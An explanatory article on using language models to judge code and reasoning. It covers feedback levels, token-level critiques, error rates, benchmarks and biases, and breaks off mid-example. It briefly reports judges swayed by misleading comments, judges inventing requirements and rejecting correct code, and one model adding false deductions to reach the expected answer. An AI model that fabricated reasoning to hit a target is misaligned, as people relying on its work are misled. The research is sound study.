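# Language models as judges of code and reasoning: token-level critiques, revision suggestions and how far to trust them

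## What does a language model produce when it judges code or reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters in English. The model processes code the same way, as a sequence of tokens that represent brackets, operators and spaces as well as names.

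People can also ask a language model to assess a text instead of writing one. A model in this role is called a judge. Its verdict is a short decision, which can be "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a choice between two answers. Its critique is a written explanation of what is right or wrong with the text. The text usually comes from another model and may be a program or a chain of reasoning, which is the written-out steps by which a model reaches an answer.

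### Why use a model as a judge?

The alternatives to model judges are expensive or crude. Experienced developers assess code most dependably, but their time is expensive and they tire. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of model judges in software engineering, cites a survey in which 84% of researchers in the field agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it requires.

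For code, the obvious substitute is a test, which runs the program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. But somebody has to write the tests and set up an environment to run the program. A test suite also covers only the inputs its writer thought of, and its results don't show whether the code is readable.

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, which count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference answer, require the least computation. They suit code badly because two programs can compute the same thing with few tokens in common, and a program that differs from the reference only in the order of two arguments can be useless. *CodeRL* (2022) notes that text matching correlates poorly with program correctness, so its early system for training code-writing models avoided it as a training signal.

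A model judge can work without tests or a reference answer, and it can comment on readability as easily as on correctness. Research on such judges grew quickly. He et al. found 42 studies of them in software engineering, with one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. Of the 42, 27 dealt with generated code.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

He and colleagues define the judge as a function, written here in slightly simplified notation as judge(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F). T is the type of evaluation, C the criteria, X the item or items to assess, and R an optional reference answer. Y is the result. The explanation E and the suggestions for improvement F are both optional, so the output may be a single word or a full page.

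In pointwise judging, the model assesses one output by itself. The code-completion benchmark *DevBench* (2026) has a judge rate each completion's relevance to the surrounding code and its helpfulness, each from 0 to 5, then adds the two scores. In pairwise judging, the model sees two outputs and picks the better one. Ranking many outputs this way takes many calls. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten answers to the same question in all 45 possible pairs and gave an answer one point for each win. Rating each answer from 1 to 5 took only ten judgements but produced far more ties.

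Whether a judge should compare two answers or score each one separately depends on what the verdict is for. Pairwise ranking is central to collecting the preferences that developers train models on, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while grading and educational feedback need an absolute score. A comparison also can't show that both programs are broken, because the judge still picks one.

A rubric splits the assessment into separate criteria. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka et al., 2025) gives an example from a Java exam in which students had to write a method that reads cricket players from a file. The rubric gives one mark for each of nine steps, including creating an empty list, skipping the header line and closing the file. One student tried to create the list in a way that Java doesn't allow, and the human graders gave 8 out of 9. The program wouldn't compile, so a test suite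 would have given it zero. The paper's model judges are designed to assess the logic and leave syntax errors to a compiler.

A judge can use a rubric with either of the other formats. It can answer yes or no on each criterion for each program separately, or it can compare two programs and answer "A", "B" or "tie" on each criterion. A further step merges the answers into one preference. *CriterAlign* (2026) classifies methods of judging code by which of these two approaches they use.

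### From a bare verdict to an exact edit

Critiques also differ in how precisely they identify the fault. One scale for this comes from programming education, where a teacher may not want to give away the answer. In *Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models*, Heickal and Lan defined five levels of feedback on an incorrect program and had GPT-4 write all five for the same student submission.

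A small broken function shows what each level amounts to. It belongs to QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with a bug on a single line, which Lin, Koppel and colleagues, in *QuixBugs*, assembled from a contest that gave programmers one minute to find the fix. The function should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Without a redundant `else`, it reads:

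```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`. The call `gcd(35, 21)` should return 7, but `35 % 21` is 14, so the function calls `gcd(14, 21)`. Since `14 % 21` is also 14, it repeats that call until Python stops it. Claude Haiku found the fault by this same trace when it reviewed the function in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026).

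| Level | What the feedback contains | For the gcd function |
|---|---|---|
| 0, yes/no | Whether the program is correct | "Incorrect." |
| 1, test case | An input on which it fails, with the expected and the actual output | gcd(35, 21) should return 7; it never returns. |
| 2, hint | The error in general terms, with no edit | "The recursion gets no closer to its stopping case." |
| 3, location | The faulty lines, without the mistake itself | "Look at the last line." |
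| 4, edit | The change that repairs the program | Replace `gcd(a % b, b)` with `gcd(b, a % b)`. |

The edit makes the remainder the second argument, so gcd(35, 21) leads to gcd(21, 14), then gcd(14, 7), then gcd(7, 0), and the function returns 7. Princeton University's *euclid.py*, a teaching version of the algorithm, uses the same argument order.

The faulty line is mathematically sound, since 14 and 21 have the same greatest common divisor as 35 and 21. But the second argument never changes, so the function never reaches its stopping case unless that argument was zero to begin with. A judge that checked only whether each call preserved the right answer would accept the program.

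Much of the feedback models write in practice is revision suggestions, which address the output as a whole and describe how to change it without marking the exact place. For gcd, a suggestion might be "Make sure the second argument shrinks with every call." The recipient still has to work out which expression to pass as the second argument. On the ladder, a revision suggestion falls somewhere between the hint, which must not propose a change, and the edit, which spells the change out. Prompts often ask for such suggestions directly. For code, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has the judge assess correctness and readability, then continue under the words "Suggestions for improvement".

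The ladder orders feedback by how much of the solution it gives away, not by how easy it is to check. A failing test case is near the bottom, but anyone can run it and see whether it fails. A hint gives away more and can be vague enough to fit several bugs. Models also don't always give the level of feedback that the prompt requests. In the example Heickal and Lan give, GPT-4's "location" feedback explains the faulty condition, which their definition of that level rules out. GPT-4's level-4 feedback also often contained a whole new program instead of a small edit.

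### What "token-level" feedback marks

Location can be finer than a line. A token-level critique ties feedback to particular tokens, and in gcd the natural ones to mark are those between the brackets of the recursive call:

`return gcd(` **`a % b, b`** `)`

The argument list is about five tokens, depending on the tokenizer. None of them is wrong by itself, since the repaired line contains the same five in another order. There are two defensible ways to mark the error. Someone reading from left to right could mark only the `a` right after `gcd(`, where the repaired program has `b`. A programmer would more likely mark all five tokens.

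Feedback called "token-level" therefore mostly starts from larger units of text. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique and quote the good and poor stretches of the output. Each token then received +1 if it was in a good stretch, −1 if it was in a poor one and 0 otherwise. In the gcd example, the five tokens would each get −1, and the correct test for `b == 0` might get +1. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with edited lines and divided each line's share evenly among its tokens, reasoning that single tokens carry little meaning in code.

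A linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes and poor style, reports where each problem is, and *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) maps these reports to the tokens responsible. A unit test's outcome isn't tied to a particular place in the code, so the paper's method spreads it evenly over all the code's tokens.

*CodeRL* is an exception. It uses a second model, trained to predict how the finished program will do on its tests, to estimate a separate value for each token. The argument for scoring individual tokens is that one stray space can break a program. For human readers, identifying the line is usually enough. The review comments in *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), for example, give a file, a function, a line and a rationale.

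In a chain of reasoning, the usual unit is the step. Suppose a model works out the same divisor step by step. Step 1 correctly divides 35 by 21 and leaves 14. Step 2 divides 21 by 14 but gives a remainder of 6 instead of 7. Step 3 divides 14 by 6 and leaves 2, step 4 divides 6 by 2 and leaves 0, and the model answers 2. Steps 3 and 4 divide correctly but rely on the wrong remainder from step 2, so a step-level critique should mark step 2. Finding the step that introduces the error, or the corresponding line or token in a program, is called error localisation.

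### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A judge that only accepts or rejects can fail in two directions.

| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Correct verdict | False acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection | Correct verdict |

Researchers fill in such a table by comparing verdicts with test results, as *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) does for small models. It calls false rejections "false negatives" and false acceptances "false positives". Those labels are reversed in any study that treats finding a bug as the positive result, so "false rejection" and "false acceptance" are less likely to be misread. The table's accuracy also depends on the tests, because an incorrect program that passes a weak suite is counted as correct.

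The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. When most of the code is correct, even a modest false-rejection rate can make many of the judge's rejections wrong. For example, if both rates are 10% and the judge reviews 100 programs, 10 of which are buggy, it rejects 9 of the buggy programs and 9 of the 90 correct ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms.

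Neither rate measures whether the critique is accurate. A judge could reject the gcd function but blame the line `if b == 0`. Its verdict would count as correct, but a developer who followed the critique would edit a line that already works. Evaluations therefore need to measure verdicts, locations and fixes separately.

### What people do with a judgement

One use of a judge is to pick which of a model's several answers to keep. This requires only a verdict. Zhou and colleagues also had the judge rank unfinished programs and solutions line by line, so that the model continued only the most promising ones.

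A critique can also guide revision. The model that wrote the answer receives the critique and rewrites the answer, perhaps over several rounds. The critique's wording now matters, and so does the difference between its accuracy and its downstream utility, which is how much it improves the revisions that follow. For example, "Look at the last line" is accurate about gcd but may still lead to a bad repair.

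The remaining use is supplying a reward for reinforcement learning. The model under training, called the policy, samples several outputs for the same task, and each output receives a reward, such as 1 for passing all the tests and 0 for failing any. Training then adjusts the policy so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. GRPO, a common method that *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes, compares each output with the group sampled for the same task. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts at gcd passes, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely.

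A judge can provide the reward when there are no tests, or add to the reward from tests. *ExecuCritic* trains a critic, a judge whose main job is to write critiques, to return a critique and a score between 0 and 1. But a single score for a whole program doesn't separate the correct parts from the faulty ones. In a failed attempt at gcd, the score penalizes the correct stopping case along with the faulty call. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with a 50-line patch, where a single pass or fail doesn't show which edits helped. If the judge marked the right tokens, the penalty could apply to the faulty call alone.

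## How often is a judge's verdict on code right?

A reward from a judge is only as good as the judge's verdicts. Researchers have measured accuracies on code from barely above chance to 97%. Much of that range comes from differences between models and in how hard the faults are to see. All these judges read the code without running it.

### Newer models judge correctness far better

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested eight models of the 2023 generation, from the small DeepSeek Coder 1.3B to GPT-4-turbo. The models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, written by either human programmers or the same eight models. Each judge read a task description and one function, and the researchers compared its verdict with the result of a test suite. They had excluded 26 Java problems and one Python problem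 because a function that did nothing useful could pass the tests.

GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight models but still did poorly. On Java it rejected 28% of the correct functions and accepted 50% of the faulty ones. On Python it rejected 54% of the correct functions and accepted 35% of the faulty ones. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, on a scale where 0 means two sets of verdicts agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly. Some of the smaller models often gave no verdict.

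*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest tasks. Each pair has a good and a bad answer to the same task, and the judge has to pick the good one. The answers are whole programs in 2,103 pairs, repairs to a program that had failed in 2,409, and unit tests (each an input with the output it should produce) in 840. A program or repair counts as good only if it passes every test for the problem. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

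| Judge | Reasons at length first? | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 53.2% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 54.8% |

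Accuracy varies widely around the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program in 99% of the easy pairs and 62% of the hard ones. Scores on the hard pairs are low partly because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many strong judges got a pair wrong. Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, was right on 88% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 61% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes, so a judge that works well on the current policy may do worse on its successor.

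Picking the best of several answers is harder still, because one wrong comparison can make the final choice wrong. In a test with five programs per problem, the judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, and in 42% when Gemini had written them itself.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests the newest models covered here on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It has 114 pairs of hardware modules. Each pair has one correct and one buggy module, and simulation confirmed the labels. The judge sees the specification and a single module, and must say whether the module is correct or buggy. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about 97% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 93% and the older GPT-4.1 70%.

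The rise from 82% to 97% doesn't measure a year's progress, because the tasks differ. Most of the buggy modules are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are weaker than most of the judges. On the 22 pairs that at least half of the judges got wrong, the best judge classified both modules correctly only 77% of the time. Release date is also a rough guide to a judge's accuracy. The reasoning model o4-mini, from 2025, scored 91%, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 84%.

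### Why reasoning before the verdict helps

On CodeJudgeBench, Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times its size and was built for judging. Extra training as a judge didn't help the reasoning models either. RM-R1-32B averaged 62.6%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-32B averaged 72.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training sets for judges contain too little code. They attribute reasoning models' lead to self-checking, since these models use more tokens for their analysis and can recheck it.

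For example, a judge finds the `gcd` bug from the previous section by following the calls until one repeats. A model that writes down each call can use it to work out the next, but if it answers at once, it has to reach a verdict without those intermediate results.

Mahmud tested three models that normally gave short answers and, by default, wrote the verdict before the reason. Asking for the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step, but still give the verdict first, tripled the length of their output and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, with GPT-4.1 rising from 70% to 86%.

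A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning written after a verdict can't change it. In 15 responses the explanation contradicted the verdict above it. Gemma 4, for example, judged a module correct, but its explanation then showed that the module computed XOR when the specification required the opposite, XNOR.

Order can't be the whole explanation, though, because the CodeJudgeBench prompt told general-purpose judges to write their own solution before comparing the two answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still averaged only 59%. Reasoning models probably benefit both from having learned to check their work and from having room to do it. The benefit disappears at the top of the range, where Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 97.4% on the hardware modules both with and without extended thinking.

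Asking the same judge several times did not improve accuracy when Mahmud took the majority of five verdicts per module from each of three models. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, so most of the errors were systematic.

### Order, wording and appearance

Some systematic errors come from factors unrelated to whether the code works, such as the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers in a CodeJudgeBench pair changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when the correct answer came second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem but again produces many ties. When Qwen3-32B rated programs from 1 to 5, it scored the correct program higher in 39% of pairs, lower in 11%, and the same in 49%.

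The wording of the prompt can have a much larger effect on a weak judge. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, reused the CodeJudgeBench pairs and added a short note to the prompt about each answer, leaving the code untouched. One note described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant. These are the results for whole programs with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model:

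| Note in the prompt | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% |
| First answer sounds confident | 93% | 8% |
| First answer is long and detailed | 30% | 72% |

With the note about tone, the judge picked the first answer almost every time. Two runs on the same pair agreed 59% of the time without the note and 86% with it, so high agreement between runs may only reflect a consistent bias.

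It is unclear how far this applies to strong judges. Zhao and colleagues also report scores for an unnamed GPT model, but these are hard to accept as separate evidence. In all 12 conditions, the GPT model's overall score on programs is exactly 12.48 points above that of Qwen3-4B, the other small judge. The gap is also constant for repairs (8.50 points) and unit tests (19.03 points). Two models measured independently would not differ by the same amount in every condition. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs.

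The evidence on larger models is better for features of the code itself. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 human-written contest programs in five languages, half of them correct. They removed the comments, made changes that don't affect what a program does, and gave both versions to six models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows GPT-4o's errors on the Java programs.

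| Change to the program | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 36.7% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 8.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it | 19.9% | 32.7% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 40.2% | 21.5% |
| Random letters as variable names | 15.2% | 44.2% |
| An extra function that nothing calls | 18.5% | 41.2% |

The comments changed how readily GPT-4o accepted a program more than how well it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones, so they mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect, and in ordinary software a comment can easily go out of date when somebody edits the code beneath it. The random names and the unused function raised both error rates.

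Prompting the judges to write test cases before scoring didn't remove these biases. Deleting every comment as a remedy also discards useful information. When Jiang and colleagues did this, average accuracy across 12 judges fell by about one percentage point.

### Agreement with developers and other raters

Tests can't show which of two answers a developer would rather use. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, predicted developers' real choices, using about 500 from each of three settings. The best judge matched the developer on 68% of code completions, 67% of chat answers and 56% of requested edits. These figures exclude cases where swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's pick.

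When judges and developers disagreed about completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code looked functionally right and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they favoured long explanations, while developers preferred answers that addressed the details of their problem.

People also make mistakes on this task, so a score of 56% is less bad than it looks. The majority vote of a group of annotators matched the original developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. Each figure is based on only 30 examples, so the margin of error is roughly 13 to 17 points either way. The gap between judges and people is therefore clearest for completions and could be small in chat.

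He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, compared model judges with people more carefully, using ratings of code summaries, commit messages and the readability of Java code. For each human rater, they measured how well that person agreed with the median of the other raters, then compared this with the judge's agreement. The raters often disagreed. For readability, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.23 among nine students.

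Even against that standard, the best judges from the original studies (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) agreed with the panel less overall than a held-out person did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Newer models have improved at judging correctness, but that improvement hasn't carried over to these more subjective ratings.

Earlier results had suggested that model judges beat people on the items people dispute most. He et al. attribute much of this apparent advantage to how researchers select those items. When items are chosen because the raters disagreed, those raters are bound to agree poorly with one another, but a rater outside the group isn't affected in the same way. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage.

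### Why 91% agreement can be worse than no judge

Raw agreement, the share of items on which judge and human reach the same verdict, is also a poor guide when most items are correct. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Experts labelled about 7.5% of the feedback invalid and the rest valid, and 14 models then judged it. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

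Take a judge at exactly 96% and 25%, and give it 1,000 pieces of feedback in that proportion:

| | Valid (925) | Invalid (75) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 888 | 56 |
| **Judge rejects** | 37 | 19 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 888 + 19 = 907 items, or 90.7%. A rule that accepted every item unread would agree on 92.5%. Cohen's kappa for this judge is about 0.24, and its agreement would drop to 60.5% on a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid items. Of its 56 rejections, 37 are false alarms.

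Choosing a judge by raw agreement can also mean rejecting the one that catches the most mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of the 14 judges, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. On the same 1,000 items, it would agree with the experts about 81.5% of the time, well below the rule of accepting all feedback without reading it.

Adding judges helps a little if the voting rule allows for their leniency. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

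### What makes a judge lenient or harsh?

The 12 models that reviewed hardware modules in Mahmud mostly made the opposite error, wrongly rejecting correct modules 325 times and missing 59 bugs. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejections ranged from 2% to 59% of the correct modules.

| Judge | What it judged | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on student programs | under 4% | over 75% |
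| GPT-4-turbo (Crupi and colleagues) | Java functions | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-4-turbo (Crupi and colleagues) | Python functions | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (Moon and colleagues) | Java contest programs | 14% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Moon and colleagues) | Java contest programs | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 (Mahmud) | Verilog modules | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mahmud) | Verilog modules | 29% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Mahmud) | Verilog modules | 2% | 4% |

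The proportion of faulty items doesn't explain the difference, because neither rate depends on it and a judge given one item at a time has no information about it. The choice of model explains part of the difference, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to err in opposite directions on the same programs with the same prompt. But the direction isn't fixed for a given model, since GPT-4-turbo was lenient on Java and harsh on Python.

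The kind of item being judged probably matters a great deal. A specification contains many requirements, and one apparent violation is enough to reject the code. In the hardware test, judges misapplied Verilog's rules, rejected legal syntax from its newer dialect, and invented requirements about timing or reset style. Farrag cites a similar result from Tong and Zhang (2024), in which a judge was too strict because it demanded unnecessary error handling. Feedback on a student's program offers fewer grounds for rejection. The program is faulty, so most criticisms sound plausible, and a judge has to work out what the code does to see that one is false.

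Accuracy also depends on where the faults come from. The invalid feedback came from models that were also among the judges, and one strong model may miss a mistake that another made. Most of the hardware bugs came from weaker models. Artificial bugs are even easier to catch. On the same 42 designs, the 12 hardware reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted by changing one operator. GPT-4-turbo flagged at least 88% of the bugs inserted in functions it had previously accepted. But it also changed its verdict on about 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless rewrites, so part of its success came from a general tendency to flag code as faulty.

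Label errors can also make a judge look lenient. Mahmud found six modules labeled buggy that did the same thing as the correct version and failed only because of how the simulator worked. They made up half of the missed bugs before they were removed.

The prompt is the easiest of these factors to change. Putting the reason before the verdict made the weaker hardware reviewers more accurate, mainly by cutting false rejections. More elaborate prompts can increase false rejections, according to work by Jin and Chen that Mahmud cites. These studies differ in several ways, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. A team that wants to use a judge needs to measure both error rates on its own material.

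That material should include code by people if the judge is going to review people's work. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all the correct Java functions but 47% of the human-written ones, all of which passed their tests. The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model than code from other models.

A harsh judge can also be right by accident, since a model that rejects most code will reject most buggy code. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

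## Can a judge find the exact place where an error begins?

Llama 3.3 70B flagged far more buggy hardware modules than it could explain, so detecting an error and locating it are partly separate abilities. Researchers mostly test the ability to locate errors on mathematics, where solutions already come in steps and an expert can often identify the faulty one.

### Naming the first wrong step

Much of this testing goes back to *ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues. The judge reads a problem and a solution in numbered steps, then returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Only the earliest error counts, because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong result.

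The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Twelve versions of the open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled them. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts per solution, kept it only if three gave the same label, and discarded about 30%. The experts also found many errors that a check of the final answer would miss. In the hardest of the four subsets, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

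The score, called F1, combines two accuracies: *a*, the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the exact step where the error begins, and *b*, the share of correct solutions that it passes. Naming an adjacent step does not count. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which stays low if either is low. A judge that passes everything has *a* = 0 and *b* = 100%, so its F1 is 0, although the plain average would be 50%.

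*GPRM*, by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026), compares models on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest average F1, at 87.9, followed by 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter step checker that the researchers trained and 61.9 for GPT-4o. The best current models may well do better, since o1-mini came out in 2024 and the comparison includes no general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026.

Small specialised checkers still depend heavily on human labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on pseudo-labels in place of human ones had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The strongest checker in that comparison was trained on additional large-scale step labels.

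### Why a location is harder than a verdict

Random guessing would correctly judge whether a solution is flawed half the time, but would find the step where the error begins only a tenth of the time in a ten-step solution. A judge can also correctly reject a flawed solution while blaming a sound step, which counts as a correct verdict but not as finding the error.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges grade a whole solution and how well they find its first wrong step, using the same solutions for both. The dataset contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. The table shows F1 scores for both tasks.

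| Judge | Verdict | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The judges labelled every step for the verdict, and the researchers rejected any solution with a step marked wrong, but the judges had to name one step directly for the location.

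Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 here. That F1 score and its average accuracy of 49.4% together imply that one of its two accuracies was about 98% and the other about 1%. It almost certainly passed nearly all the correct solutions and found almost none of the errors, since Pandit and colleagues observe that weak judges mark nearly every step as correct. The solutions they collected came from much stronger models than those in ProcessBench, so the mistakes were harder to see.

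Models sometimes seem to know a rule of inference but fail to apply it in the middle of a longer argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used logic proofs that a program can check, so its results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a step. Models often wrote proofs with an invalid inference, then rejected the same inference when they saw it by itself.

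### Does it help to see the right answer?

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether having the correct solution helps models find errors, as it helps a teacher marking homework. They used 1,002 wrong student attempts at grade-school word problems, averaging about six steps, and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from the PRM800K collection, averaging about 13. Every solution contained an error, so the models only had to locate where it began.

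Each model tried to locate the first error under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it also saw the reference solution. In the third, it rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, with as few changes as possible, and then compared the student's work with that corrected version. The table gives the percentage of first errors located exactly.

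| Model | Grade school: alone | With reference | With corrected version | Harder: alone | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18 | – | – | 10 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 50 | 61 | 20 | 24 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 62 | 65 | 24 | 40 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 65 | 39 | 44 | 49 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 21 |

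The reference solution raised accuracy by 4 to 15 points for five of the six models, but they still missed more than a third of the errors in the easier set and about half or more in the harder one. The corrected version raised accuracy by up to 12 more points, with the largest gain for Llama 3 70B. For GPT-4o on grade-school problems, the gain was only one point.

The benefit probably comes from alignment. A corrected version of the student's own work lines up with the original step by step, and the first mismatch is the error. A reference solution can take a different route. In one problem about kitchens on a space station, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference took three steps and had no x. The two didn't match until the student's fourth step. Srivatsa and colleagues found that the most informative feature for predicting success was how well the comparison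 solution matched the student's work, while whether the model could solve the problem itself hardly mattered.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math often copied the student's mistake into its corrected version, then added false deductions later so that the final answer came out right. In one such case, it could solve the same problem from scratch, including the step the student got wrong.

All this assumes that somebody has a correct solution. A maths teacher does, and so does a developer training a model on exercises with known answers, but a reviewer of new code normally doesn't.

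### Do numbered steps help?

A simpler way to help a judge find an error is to split the text into numbered pieces. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models, from 3 to 120 billion parameters, solve mathematics, science and common-sense problems one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked it to find the first bad step in its own reasoning. In one condition the model saw numbered steps and gave the number of the bad one, and in the other it saw the same reasoning as continuous text and quoted the faulty passage.

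The reasoning before the chosen point was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases when the steps were numbered, depending on the model, and in 17% to 67% when they weren't. Larger models did better with numbered steps. Both conditions used the same reasoning, so the advantage comes from how the model saw it and how it had to answer.

This measure is more forgiving than ProcessBench's. A model that always chose step 1 would get a perfect result, because nothing precedes step 1. The larger models didn't do this, and their most common answer was the reference step. But the reference steps also came from models. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku each picked a step, and Samanta and colleagues took the majority choice, or the median if all three differed. All three agreed on 68% of the solutions.

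Locating the error accurately also made repair more likely. When the model restarted from an error-free beginning, it reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as when the part it kept still contained the first mistake. Some of that difference may arise because, on easier problems, a model is better at both finding the mistake and avoiding it the next time.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

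An error often begins at a different step from the one that looks wrong. Suppose a class of 30 children has 6 more girls than boys, and the problem is to find the number of boys.

1. An even split would give 15 girls and 15 boys.
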